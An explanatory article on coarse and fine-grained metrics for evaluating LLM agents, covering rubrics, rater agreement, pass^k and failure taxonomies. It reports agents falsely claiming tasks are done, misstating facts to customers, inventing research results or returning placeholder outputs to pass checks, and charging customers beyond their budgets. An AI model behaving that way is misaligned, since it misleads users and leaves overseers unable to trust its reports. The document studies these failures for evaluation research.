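# Fine-grained and coarse metrics for evaluating the behaviour of LLM agents

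## What makes a metric for agent behaviour coarse or fine-grained?

An LLM agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM) decides what to do next and acts through software tools. The usual measure of an agent, the share of tasks it completes, is a coarse metric because it combines many different behaviours into one number. A fine-grained metric measures one specific behaviour that an observer can point to in the record of a run, such as whether the agent recovered after a tool returned an error. It may expose failures that a coarse metric hides in an average. However, fine-grained metrics take more work to write and apply, and they can describe one dataset better than they describe the agent.

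### From a run to a success rate

A language model on its own can explain how to book a flight, but an agent can book it. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, a survey by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), uses this example to describe the parts of an agent. The user gives an instruction, and the LLM plans a sequence of actions, such as searching for flights on a given date. A tool unit carries out each action by calling an outside system, typically with a function name and arguments. A perception unit converts the result, such as a page of prices or a seat map, into something the LLM can read. A memory unit stores earlier observations and actions. The LLM then picks its next action based on the result, and the loop repeats until the run ends.

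The trajectory, or trace, is the full record of one such run: its messages, actions, tool results and final answer. Trajectories get long. Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* that they include tool calls, observations, retries and external outputs, and that much of this text is of little use for diagnosing a fault. An agent that operates a desktop computer can take hundreds of steps in a run. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hired people to label such runs step by step for *OSWorld-Pro*, each task took an annotator between 5 and 20 hours.

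A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of checking the results, and it reduces each run to a pass or a fail. In OSWorld, a widely used benchmark for desktop agents, a program compares the files that the agent leaves behind with reference files. For a flight booking, the check might search the airline's database for a ticket with the right name and date. The success rate is the number of passes divided by the number of tasks. The check doesn't measure how the agent reached the result, so two agents that behave quite differently can get the same score. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) illustrates this with a pair of tool-using agents.

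### Four ways to add detail

Evaluators can make a success rate more detailed by splitting it by task type, scoring steps or subgoals, measuring particular behaviours, or replacing pass/fail with a graded scale. Researchers tend to call all of these "fine-grained", which causes confusion because a metric can be very detailed in one respect and crude in the others.

Splitting by task type keeps the pass/fail verdict and sorts the tasks into groups. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finish the work that the company's researchers give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), between 1 August and 18 October the agents succeeded without human intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and on 25% of tasks that involved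 writing code for running and serving models. OpenAI also grouped tasks by how long a person would need to do them. In October the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 23% and 13% in March. The mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the rise may come from researchers choosing better what to delegate, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes.

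These numbers help a manager decide which work to hand over, but they are much less useful to an engineer who has to fix the serving code. The 25% is compatible with agents that misread the codebase, never ran the tests or gave up after the first error. The breakdown is finer by task but contains no information about behaviour.

A task counted as a success may still have needed human help. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* used an AI classifier to estimate task outcomes and excluded cases where the outcome was uncertain. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that data had needed at least one human intervention. Counting interventions is slightly finer-grained than recording success alone, because it captures something about how the agent achieved the result.

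Scoring by step or subgoal is finer-grained still. OSWorld-Pro contains 305 desktop tasks, which Wang and colleagues broke into 2,814 subgoals by prompting a language model and having people correct its output. A task has 9.2 subgoals on average, and each depends on the ones before it. An agent that fails at the first subgoal and one that fails at the ninth both score zero if only the final files are checked, but they score differently on the share of subgoals completed. The annotators also labelled every step with the subgoal it targeted, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it.

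Fine-grained agent benchmarks are scarce. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) sorted 44 agent benchmarks, released between February 2023 and February 2026, by whether they evaluate single turns, milestones or whole trajectories, and described the shortage of the more detailed ones as severe. The shortage also matters for training, because a reward for the whole trajectory doesn't show which of its many steps deserve the credit (*AgentProcessBench*, 2026).

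A subgoal such as "Export the chart as a PDF" belongs to one task, but a behaviour such as "repeats a failed click without changing anything" can occur in any task, so measures of behaviour apply across tasks. *GroundEval* (2026) describes a benchmark, TRAJECT-Bench, that tests whether an agent selects the right tool, fills in the arguments correctly and makes dependent calls in the right order. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 occasionally spent more than 50 steps on actions irrelevant to any subgoal, in runs where it completed every subgoal. Such a run gets a perfect subgoal score, so detecting the wasted steps requires a measure of irrelevant actions.

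The remaining choice is the scale used to score a run. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) scores conversations between agents and users against grading notes, which are short statements of what should happen in the run. A run that satisfies seven of ten notes fails under a rule that requires all ten, passes under a rule with a threshold of 0.7, and receives 0.7 on a graded scale. The paper also defines a measure that takes the agent's best progress over several attempts at each task and then averages over tasks, so attempts at one task that score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 count as 0.9. Taking the best attempt is reasonable for measuring what an agent can achieve, but it poorly reflects what a user should expect. A graded score also doesn't identify the fault, because the run scores 0.7 whichever three notes the agent missed.

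### Rubrics and the judges that apply them

Ordinary code can detect some behaviours, such as an agent making the same tool call five times in a row. Detecting others requires reading the trajectory. Human reading is slow, so evaluators increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or label the run. The judge's written criteria are called a rubric.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, borrows three levels of detail from educational assessment. A holistic rubric produces a single overall judgment, which for the flight-booking agent might be a mark out of ten for the whole run. An analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately. For the same agent, these might be respecting the user's budget, using the website competently and reporting the outcome honestly. An atomic rubric consists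 of minimal yes-or-no propositions, which here might include "the agent showed the user the final fare before paying". The judge decides only whether each thing happened, not how good it was.

Chen and colleagues hesitate to count holistic rubrics as rubrics, and regard them as a precursor, because they want criteria that are explicit, structured, separable into independent units and open to independent checking. Holistic rubrics are nevertheless common in practice. In a prompt printed in *AJ-Bench* (2026), the judge is given an entire trajectory and told to look for errors, consider whether the steps are logical, write a detailed explanation and finish with a one-word verdict, true or false. The explanation may identify the exact fault, but a developer with a thousand free-text explanations cannot count how often each fault occurred without labelling them first.

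The survey also distinguishes output-level rubrics, which address the final response, from process-level rubrics, which address the intermediate steps. This distinction is independent of the scale above. Chen and colleagues classify HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, as atomic but output-level, because its criteria are narrow and concern only the response. They classify *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 study of mathematical reasoning, as process-level but holistic. A judge can mark every step of a run right or wrong without identifying any specific behaviour.

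### Two agents with the same score

In a hypothetical example, agents A and B each attempt the same 100 customer-service tasks, 50 bookings and 50 refunds, with ten subgoals per task. Each agent completes 60 tasks. When agent A fails, it usually stops early and admits that work remains, whereas agent B usually says in its last message that the job is done when it isn't.

To count such failures, an evaluator needs a failure taxonomy. This is a list of defined failure types, often arranged in levels from broad parent categories down to specific leaf labels. In this example, the parent category "ending errors" contains the leaf labels "stops early" and "claims success falsely". Each agent also has six failures of other kinds.

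| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 60% | Nothing specific |
| Success by task type | 72% of bookings, 48% of refunds | 72% of bookings, 48% of refunds | Improve refunds in both agents |
| Subgoals completed | 76% | 92% | Work on A first |
| Parent category: ending errors | 34 runs | 34 runs | Change how both agents end a run |
| Leaf label: stops early | 30 runs | 5 runs | Have A retry and continue while work remains |
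| Leaf label: claims success falsely | 4 runs | 29 runs | Have B check the records before it reports |

The subgoal row is the misleading one, because it makes Agent B look better than Agent A. B completes eight subgoals in its average failed run and A only four, but B leaves 29 customers believing they have a ticket or refund that does not exist, while most of the customers A fails know they have to call someone. A more detailed metric that measures the wrong thing can make a developer more confident in a wrong conclusion than the plain success rate would.

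The parent category doesn't distinguish the agents either, because it combines the two faults and the differences cancel out. Only the leaf labels show the difference, and each agent needs a different fix. An instruction to persist would do little for B, which already gets most of the way through its tasks, and an instruction to verify before claiming success would do little for A, which seldom makes a false claim.

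The leaf labels also leave out why a run failed. Agent A might stop early because it hits a limit on the number of steps, or because its instructions tell it to hand difficult cases to a person, and each cause needs a different fix. A count of failure types also leaves out the 60 successful runs. A yes-or-no metric such as "the agent checked the record before announcing the result" would apply to all 100 runs, and might show that B never checks and that many of its successes were luck.

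The leaf labels can also overlap. An agent that stops at the fourth subgoal and announces that everything is finished fits both. In the table, such a run is labelled by its final message, so it counts as a false claim. Two people who had not agreed on that rule would produce different tables from the same trajectories.

### Agreement and held-out data

The standard measure of whether two raters apply a label in the same way is Cohen's kappa. It corrects for the agreement that they would reach by chance:

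kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. Suppose two people read the same 100 trajectories and each flags 15 for false claims of success. Both flag the same 10 trajectories, neither flags 80, and they disagree about the other 10, so their observed agreement is 0.90. Given how often each person flags a trajectory, the agreement expected by chance is 0.15 × 0.15 (both flag it) plus 0.85 × 0.85 (neither does), or 0.745. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61, well below the observed agreement.

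Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare behaviours, which fine-grained metrics often measure. If a fault occurs in 5 runs out of 100, a judge that never flags anything agrees with a perfect observer 95% of the time, but its kappa is 0.

Human raters can agree closely on detailed labels when the definitions are clear. In OSWorld-Pro, where an annotator and a reviewer labelled the same steps independently, kappa was 0.987 for which subgoal a step targeted and 0.940 for whether the step completed it. Kappa was lower for whether the step made progress (0.869) and whether the subgoal was feasible (0.847). Wang and colleagues suspect that these two labels are more subjective. For example, a menu option can seem not to exist until someone opens the right submenu.

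High agreement between raters does not show that a label will be useful on new runs. To test that, an evaluator needs held-out data, which are trajectories kept aside while the metrics are being written and used only to test them. For example, a developer might read Agent B's failed bookings and define a false claim as the phrase "your booking is confirmed" with no ticket in the database. Two raters would apply that definition with a kappa near 1, but it would catch nothing on held-out refund tasks, where the agent falsely writes that the money is on its way. Held-out bookings from the same airline would not have exposed the flaw, so it is also important to hold out tasks that differ from those used to write the metric. Zhang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to agents, using the example of one trained only on Delta's website that then has to use Frontier's.

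## What does a success rate hide?

Agents A and B in the example above completed the same share of tasks but failed in different ways. Evaluations of real agents have found similar differences, as well as serious faults in runs that count as successes. An agent can reach the right result after misinforming a customer, or fix a bug without checking that the fix works. A success rate also leaves out how far the failed runs got, how much damage they did, and whether the agent would succeed again at the same task.

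### Successes that break the rules

Customer-service agents have to follow a company's rules as well as produce a result. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark for these agents. The agent is given software tools and a written policy to follow, and it talks to a customer played by a language model. When the conversation ends, a program compares the company's database with the state it should be in. This check can't detect a false statement to the customer, because talking doesn't change the database.

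Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call a run a corrupt success if the benchmark passes it but the agent broke a rule or served the customer improperly along the way. They apply six yes-or-no checks:

- Policy compliance: the agent's actions followed the company's rules.
- Policy faithfulness: the agent described those rules correctly.
- Execution consistency: the agent's claims about its actions match what it did.
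- Data faithfulness: the facts it stated match what its tools returned.
- Intent adherence: it respected the customer's explicit wishes.
- Question fulfilment: it answered every direct question or explained why it couldn't.

Each check gives 1 or 0, and so does the benchmark's own verdict. Multiplying them gives a stricter verdict:

gated success = benchmark success × the six checks

A single failed check turns a success into a failure. Cao and colleagues tested three models on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with four attempts at each task. An LLM judge (GPT-5) read the policy, the expected result and the full transcript.

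| Tasks and model | Success rate | Gated success rate | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail: GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Retail: Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Retail: Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Airline: GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Airline: Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Airline: Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The checks changed one ranking. Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking on retail tasks by plain success rate, but came last when the checks were applied. GPT-5 stayed first in both domains.

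In one airline run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her membership as "regular", then transferred her to a human agent with a note describing her as a Gold member. The database was unchanged, as it should have been, so the run passed. In another run, Kimi-K2-Thinking made the correct booking but told the customer that a flight leaving at 11 pm left at 5 pm.

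Judge errors explain little of the result. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that the judge rejected and confirmed about 95% of the rejections. Removing the mistaken rejections would lower Mistral-Large-3's airline figure from 78% to about 74%. The team did not measure how many violations the judge missed, so the true figures could also be higher. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, which may have favoured it.

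A bigger limitation is that the gate treats every violation as equally bad. Kimi-K2-Thinking once told a customer that basic economy tickets can't be modified, without mentioning that cabin upgrades are allowed. This counts as one corrupt success, the same as when Mistral-Large-3 charged a customer $209 after agreeing on $69.

Some of the faults are in the benchmark. In one run, the agent correctly refused to cancel a ticket and offered a new booking instead. The simulated customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no turn left to make the booking. The run passed because the benchmark required the database to be unchanged. If the agent had made the booking, which the airline's policy allowed, the run would have failed.

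### Passing the tests by luck

A coding agent can also pass a task despite doing poor work. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) ran one coding agent, OpenHands, with eight language models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real software bugs and pass if the repaired code passes a set of tests. They kept the 47 tasks that had at least five passing runs, which gave them 1,136 passing runs and 679 failing ones.

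Their method compares each run with other successful runs at the same task. A rule-based program labels every action as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. It then merges several passing runs, excluding the one being evaluated, into a graph where shared steps form a common path and different approaches form branches.

Each run then gets a score from 0 to 100. A quarter of the score depends on how much of the closest path the run covers, and another quarter on how coherent the work is:

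coherence = forward moves / (forward moves + backtracks) × (1 − blind retries / all transitions)

Going from editing code to testing it is a forward move, and going from testing back to exploring is a backtrack. In a blind retry, the agent repeats a failed action with little change. A run with 8 forward moves, 2 backtracks and 3 blind retries among 15 transitions has a coherence of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Other comparisons with the successful runs make up 40% of the score, and the outcome makes up the last 10%.

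Sahoo and colleagues call a passing run a lucky pass if it scores below 47. Of the passing runs, 10.7% were lucky, 69.1% "solid" and 20.2% "ideal". They based the cut-off on the threshold that best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot study, although the pilot used a somewhat different score. A lucky pass is therefore roughly a passing run that resembles a failing one. The share of lucky passes also depends on which runs are used to build the graphs. It fell to 8.3% when they rebuilt the graphs without runs by the model being scored.

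A program sorted the 122 lucky passes into five types, which form a small failure taxonomy of the sort that the next section covers.

| Type | Runs | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Brute-force convergence | 42 | Kept trying until something worked |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | Made a partial fix that the tests did not catch |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | Made a quick fix and never tested it |
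| Divergent but valid | 15 | Solved the task in an unusual way |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | Searched at length without focus |

Leaving out the 15 divergent runs, which were not lucky in any ordinary sense, lowers the share to 9.4%. The other counts are also uncertain, because Sahoo and colleagues' program assigned the types by fixed rules, without human labels.

Sixteen of the lucky passes came from one task, fixing a bug in the Python library Requests. Sahoo and colleagues describe five of the task's passing runs in detail, with quality scores from 22 to 88. In the highest-scoring run, GPT-4o found the faulty line, fixed it, added a test, ran the tests and reviewed its changes. Two of the others passed even though the program found no edit to the library's source code. Either the tests pass without a fix, which makes the success rate wrong, or the program missed an edit, which makes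 the quality score wrong.

All eight models change position when they are ranked by the average score of their passing runs instead of by pass rate. Claude Opus 4.6 falls from third to sixth, and 18.7% of its passes were lucky. GPT-4o rises from eighth to third even though it solved only 35% of its tasks. The quality ranking measures how cleanly a model works when it succeeds and would be a poor guide to which model fixes the most bugs. The order was the same on the 22 tasks that every model solved at least once, so easier tasks don't explain GPT-4o's rise.

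The passing runs also differed greatly in how many tokens (units of text) they used. Minimal and unverified fixes used 34,000 tokens on average. GPT-4.1 used 2.6 million on a one-line fix, and most of its steps came after the tests had passed.

### Shortcuts and costly failures

Some agents skip the work that a task is supposed to test. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 runs in total. They used an LLM judge to search the logs from four of the benchmarks for particular behaviours. People who checked samples of the flagged runs agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags, depending on the benchmark.

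On CORE-Bench, agents have to reproduce the results of published research by running the original code. When the code didn't run, some agents guessed the results from general knowledge or wrote invented values into the files. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, an agent returned a matrix of zeros instead of calculating the required values. On AssistantBench, whose questions require web research, agents came across the answer eight times in an online copy of the benchmark or in a paper. In two of the published examples, the agent carried on without using it. Kapoor and colleagues give examples of shortcuts but no rate, so it is unclear how much the shortcuts inflated the scores.

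Failed runs also differ in how much harm they do. A web agent that declines to answer scores zero, and so does one that leaks the user's credit card details. In the airline part of τ-bench, agents paid with the wrong card and booked business class for customers who had asked for economy. One agent charged $2,010 to a customer with a budget of $1,000.

The published examples of harmful airline bookings all come from one version of the agent, whose prompt contained tasks from the test set. Kapoor and colleagues discarded that version's success rates for this reason. The bookings still show what an agent can do wrong, but not how often an agent would do it without the leaked tasks in its prompt. The team found the leak by analysing the logs, after spending about $1,000 on the runs, and would not have noticed it from the success rates alone.

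### Progress and speed

The share of subgoals completed shows how far each failed run got. *AgentBoard* (2024) was the first benchmark to propose such a measure for agents. Its progress rate is the average, over all tasks, of:

progress = subgoals completed / subgoals in the task

*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* applies this formula to conversations, using its grading notes as the subgoals, and adds two measures of speed. If p(t) is the agent's progress by turn t, and T is the maximum number of turns, then:

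area under the curve = ∫ p(t) dt, from 0 to T

progress per turn = final progress / turns taken to reach it

Suppose two agents each complete four subgoals in a four-turn conversation. The first completes three in turn 1 and the last one in turn 4. The second completes none in turn 1, one in each of turns 2 and 3, and the other two in turn 4. Both have a progress per turn of 0.25. But if we plot the fraction of subgoals completed after each turn, starting from zero, and join the points with straight lines, the area under the line is 2.75 for the first agent and 1.25 for the second, because earlier progress adds more area.

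Early progress can be valuable, but it doesn't always mean better work. On a task that required searching for a reminder, Mistral NeMo and GPT-5 had the same progress per turn, but Mistral NeMo's area was 0.88 and GPT-5's was 0.61 (rescaled so that the maximum is 1). Mistral NeMo called its tools before asking for clarification, while GPT-5 asked first. The order hardly matters for a search, but an agent about to charge a credit card should ask first, even though doing so would lower its score.

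The speed measures better show how much effort an agent requires from its users. On easy airline tasks, GPT-4o mini's best progress over 20 attempts averaged 0.90 with both expert and inexperienced simulated users. Its best progress per turn was 0.60 with experts but only 0.37 with inexperienced users, who therefore needed longer conversations to get the same result.

### Repeated runs

LLM agents can behave differently each time they attempt a task, and an average success rate doesn't show whether the same tasks succeed every time. Two measures separate what an agent can do from what it does reliably. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, which Yao and colleagues proposed, is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates for that task are:

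pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the benchmark's score is the average over tasks. In a hypothetical example, two agents each attempt ten tasks, with four attempts per task. The steady agent always succeeds on five tasks and never on the other five, while the erratic agent succeeds on two of the four attempts at every task.

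| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Pass@2 | 50% | 83% |
| Pass^2 | 50% | 17% |

There are six ways to choose two of the erratic agent's four attempts at a task. One of these pairs contains two successes, so pass^2 is 1/6. One contains two failures and the other five contain at least one success, so pass@2 is 5/6. The erratic agent is better if a person can pick out the good attempt, and the steady one is better if nobody checks the results.

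Real agents can be very erratic. In the original τ-bench experiments, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on retail tasks was below 25%. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* reports a later test in which GPT-4o attempted 25 retail tasks from τ²-bench, a successor benchmark, 20 times each. GPT-4o completed every task at least once, but only one task all 20 times. Researchers still use pass^k, for example in *CAST* (2026), a study of how to train reliable tool-using agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) considers τ-bench well suited to measuring reliability, partly because errors can accumulate over its long conversations.

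Pass^k measures the consistency of outcomes, so an agent that misstates the baggage policy every time can still get a perfect score. Cao and colleagues combined it with their six checks. GPT-5 handled 87% of retail tasks properly in at least one of four attempts, but only 24% in all four. Without the checks, the figures were 92% and 58%.

### The case for success rates

Success rates take little work to compute, because a program can compare two databases or run a set of tests without an LLM judge or a human reader. They are also easy to check, because anyone can run the same tests on the same code. The share of corrupt successes, by contrast, depends on the judge and its instructions, and the share of lucky passes depends on where the cut-off is set.

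They also allow fair comparisons between agents that work in different ways. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) studied agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks scored only on the final state of the computer, which leaves agents free to choose their own approach. A score based on earlier successful runs can penalise an unfamiliar approach, as it did in the 15 divergent but valid runs.

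These advantages depend on a valid check. A success rate is wrong if test tasks have leaked, the tests are weak, or a database comparison rejects a legitimate booking. Researchers found each of these problems by reading trajectories.

Another argument for success rates is that a flawed step may not matter if the agent repairs it. Kapoor and colleagues found tool-use failures in 84% of successful CORE-Bench runs and 90% of failed ones, so checking for them would barely distinguish good runs from bad ones. Most successful debates between LLM agents also contain errors, as a later section describes. An evaluator who treated every error as a failure would reject many successful runs and debates.

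However, agents don't repair every error, and fatal ones can stay hidden for some time. Zhao and colleagues had people label 1,184 failed Terminal-Bench runs, starting from a language model's draft labels. Half of the runs had made their decisive error by step 7. By about step 12, half had passed the point after which they didn't recover, and by about step 16, half had shown a visible sign of trouble. A success rate records these failures only after the run is over, when it is too late to step in. The labellers worked backwards from runs they knew had failed, so these figures don't show how often agents make similar errors and recover.

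### Harms and warning signs

Some procedural faults are harmful in themselves. A customer who is told the wrong departure time may wait six hours at the airport, even if the booking is correct. Unauthorised charges and invented research results also do damage, whether or not the agent passes the final check. An evaluator who can detect such faults accurately has good reason to count them, without showing that they cause tasks to fail. Wasted tokens are also a direct cost, though a less serious one.

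Blind retries, failed tool calls and untested fixes are different because, apart from the resources they use, they matter only if they make a bad result more likely. The evidence that they do is mixed. Sahoo and colleagues found blind retries in 46% of passing runs and 45% of failing ones, so they are almost useless for predicting the outcome. Cyclic patterns, in which the agent keeps repeating the same steps, were a better predictor of failure, appearing in 34% of passing runs and 45% of failing ones.

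Checking their work seems to help agents more on some tasks than on others. On SciCode, Kapoor and colleagues counted a run as successful if it passed at least one subtask. Agents that tested their own code succeeded in 50% of runs, and the rest in 27%. On CORE-Bench, the figures were 30% and 27%. These are correlations, and a more capable model may be more likely both to check its work and to succeed anyway. The results for lucky passes also don't show that an agent with many of them will fail more often on new tasks. GPT-4o, for example, had few lucky passes but the lowest pass rate of the eight models.

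Skipping a safeguard causes harm only in some cases. An agent that changes a booking without verifying the customer's identity harms nobody if the customer is genuine, but the rule exists to stop impostors. A company can reasonably count every such omission as a fault, whether or not it causes a loss.

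## How are detailed metrics written by hand?

Researchers usually write a failure taxonomy by reading records of agents at work, noting what went wrong and sorting the notes into named types. The method comes from the social sciences. In 1967 the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced grounded theory, in which researchers build categories from their material instead of starting with a hypothesis, and keep comparing new cases with earlier ones. In a 2006 article, the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke described thematic analysis, a more flexible way to find patterns in texts such as interview transcripts.

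### From notes to definitions

An analyst starts by reading trajectories and writing short notes, without choosing from a list. For a customer-service agent, three of the notes might be:

- Says the refund is on its way, but there is no refund in the log.
- The seat change returned an error, and the agent tells the customer it's done.
- Finds the right flight, then stops without booking it.

The first two notes describe the same behaviour, so the analyst gives them the same code, "claims success falsely". The analyst codes the other note as "stops early", then groups related codes into a theme, such as "ending errors". In the finished taxonomy, the codes become leaf labels and the themes become their parent categories.

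Other people can't apply a code reliably from its name alone, so the analyst writes a definition with examples. "The agent's last message says an action is complete, but no tool result confirms it" covers both of the false claims above. It also helps to include near misses, such as an agent that promises to request a refund tomorrow. That agent may be breaking a rule, but it isn't claiming that the action is complete.

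Several people then label the same runs independently, using only the written definitions. Where they disagree, they check the run to see whether someone missed a detail or the definition allows two readings. They may reword a code, split it, or merge two codes that nobody can tell apart. They then relabel the earlier runs and test the revised codes on new runs.

The analysts stop when new runs yield no new codes, which grounded theorists call saturation. The list may still be incomplete, because a fault that occurs in 1% of runs has about a 60% chance of not appearing in any of the next 50.

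Braun and Clarke don't require coders to agree, because they regard a theme as the analyst's interpretation. Agreement matters more for agent metrics, since other people or LLM judges will have to apply the labels.

### MAST: failures in teams of agents

The best-known example is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025 and built using grounded theory. In a multi-agent system, several LLM agents divide up a task and send each other messages. One agent might write code and another review it. Six expert annotators analysed 200 traces from seven open-source systems, with an average of more than 15,000 lines per trace. The resulting taxonomy groups 14 failure modes into three categories.

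| Parent category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Specification and system design | Disobeying the task's requirements; disobeying an assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against stated reasoning |
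| Verification and termination | Stopping early; missing or incomplete checks; incorrect checks |

To test the definitions, three annotators independently labelled 15 traces, and their kappa was 0.88, which is high for a list of 14 labels. However, 15 traces can contain only a few examples of a rare mode, and a single kappa for the whole list can be high even if the annotators often disagree on one mode.

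The material also limits what MAST covers. Some of its modes, such as withholding information from another agent, can't occur with only one agent. Cemri and colleagues also define a failure as not achieving the task's objectives, so the corrupt successes described earlier don't count as failures.

### TRAIL: errors in single steps

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) labels individual steps instead of whole runs. It supports its categories mainly with earlier research on LLM errors, and industry practitioners commented on the list. The taxonomy has three levels and 20 leaf labels.

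| Parent category | Group | Leaf labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Hallucination | Invented facts; invented tool results or abilities |
| Reasoning | Information processing | Poor retrieval; misread tool output |
| Reasoning | Decision making | Misunderstood problem; wrong tool |
| Reasoning | Output generation | Formatting error; instruction not followed |
| System execution | Configuration | Wrong tool description; faulty set-up |
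| System execution | Outside services | Too many requests; failed login; service error; resource not found |
| System execution | Resource management | Resources exhausted; timeout |
| Planning and coordination | Context management | Lost context; needlessly repeated tool calls |
| Planning and coordination | Task management | Drifting from the goal; poor coordination of subtasks |

Some of these labels are far easier to apply than others. A simple program can detect the code 404, which a web service returns when it can't find a page, but finding lost context requires a close reading. LLM judges also struggle with many of these labels, as a later section describes.

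The dataset contains 148 traces of agents answering research questions and fixing software bugs. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging went through every model call and tool call. For each error they recorded the category, location, evidence and impact (low, medium or high). They found 841 errors in 575 of the 1,987 steps.

Formatting errors and ignored instructions account for 353 of the errors, or 42%. The experimental set-up probably raised this share, because Deshpande and colleagues gave the bug-fixing agent extra constraints, such as limits on output length, to bring out more errors. About 44% of the errors in output generation had a low impact, so the most common labels are not necessarily the most important.

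Deshpande and colleagues report high agreement between annotators, but they measure it by how often reviewers changed existing labels, not by kappa. Reviewers checked 63 traces and changed the labels on between 5% and 6% of the steps. Correcting labels tends to produce fewer disagreements than labelling from scratch, and most steps in the dataset contain no error to disagree about. The changes were concentrated in a few categories. In the bug-fixing traces, a third of the changes involved needlessly repeated tool calls, where the reviewer has to judge how much repetition is too much.

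### A taxonomy from papers and bug reports

A failure taxonomy can also be built from material other than trajectories. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) drafted the one in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* from 397 failures described in research papers, then tested and extended it with 1,196 failures from GitHub, a website where developers share code and report bugs. The GitHub failures came from 467 usable bug reports and proposed code changes, found among about 7,000 search results. Many of these described more than one failure, so a language model that had not seen the taxonomy split them into single failures, and people inspected the results.

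Li and colleagues set explicit rules for how finely to divide the failures. They merged labels that named the same mechanism, and split similar-looking failures that differed in cause, in the evidence needed to diagnose them, or in repair. They added a new type only if several GitHub records supported it, and after every change they reviewed the records they had already coded. They ended with 65 types in 16 families.

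They split failures so finely because a user would see the same error message for tool-call failures that need different fixes. If the agent invented an argument, the label is "tool misuse". If the request was valid but the outside service was down, the label is "external API/tool failure" (an API is the interface through which programs call a service). If the service returned a malformed reply and the agent used it without checking, the failure is attributed to both the agent and the service. Rewriting the agent's prompt won't repair a service that is down. In a sample of 50 execution failures, Li and colleagues could see how developers had fixed 17. Ten of the 17 had outside causes, and developers fixed all ten outside the agent. They fixed four of the other seven in the agent itself.

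Applying so many failure types consistently is hard. In a pilot, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of borderline cases. After the team rewrote the codebook, a second person labelled 150 GitHub failures without seeing the earlier labels. Kappa for the failure type was 0.65 on these failures and 0.72 on 80 failures from papers. A language model's labels matched the original GitHub labels more closely than the second person's did, with a kappa of 0.81 on the full set. However, the original coding drew partly on suggestions from a language model, so this agreement may not be fully independent.

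Li and colleagues then froze the list and tested it on 12 newer papers. It covered 68 of the 69 failures those papers described. The exception was "context collapse", which Li and colleagues consider a candidate for a new type. High coverage was easier to reach because the list includes general labels for failures that fit nothing more specific. The test also used only papers, so it doesn't show how well the list covers new bug reports.

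Li and colleagues warn that neither the counts from GitHub nor those from papers estimate how common a failure is in practice. External API and tool failures make up 26% of the GitHub records but 3% of those from papers, while planning failures make up less than 1% of the GitHub records and 8% of those from papers. A crashed tool call leaves an error message that a developer can paste into a bug report, whereas a poor plan may leave nothing so obvious, and researchers choose which failures to study. The records also leave out runs in which nothing went wrong, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

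### Why careful readers end up with different lists

More reading doesn't necessarily produce a longer list. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 runs, over four times as many as the MAST team, and ended with four broad patterns:

- acting before checking the facts, for example by guessing the names of database columns
- being too helpful, for example by replacing a missing company with a similar one
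- being distracted by irrelevant data
- breaking down under load, for example by producing malformed tool calls or endless repetition.

The runs came from three models that each attempted ten office-style tasks 30 times, such as editing files and querying databases. Roig started without a list and noted patterns as they appeared, then checked whether patterns found in later models also occurred in earlier ones. The method section doesn't mention a second reader.

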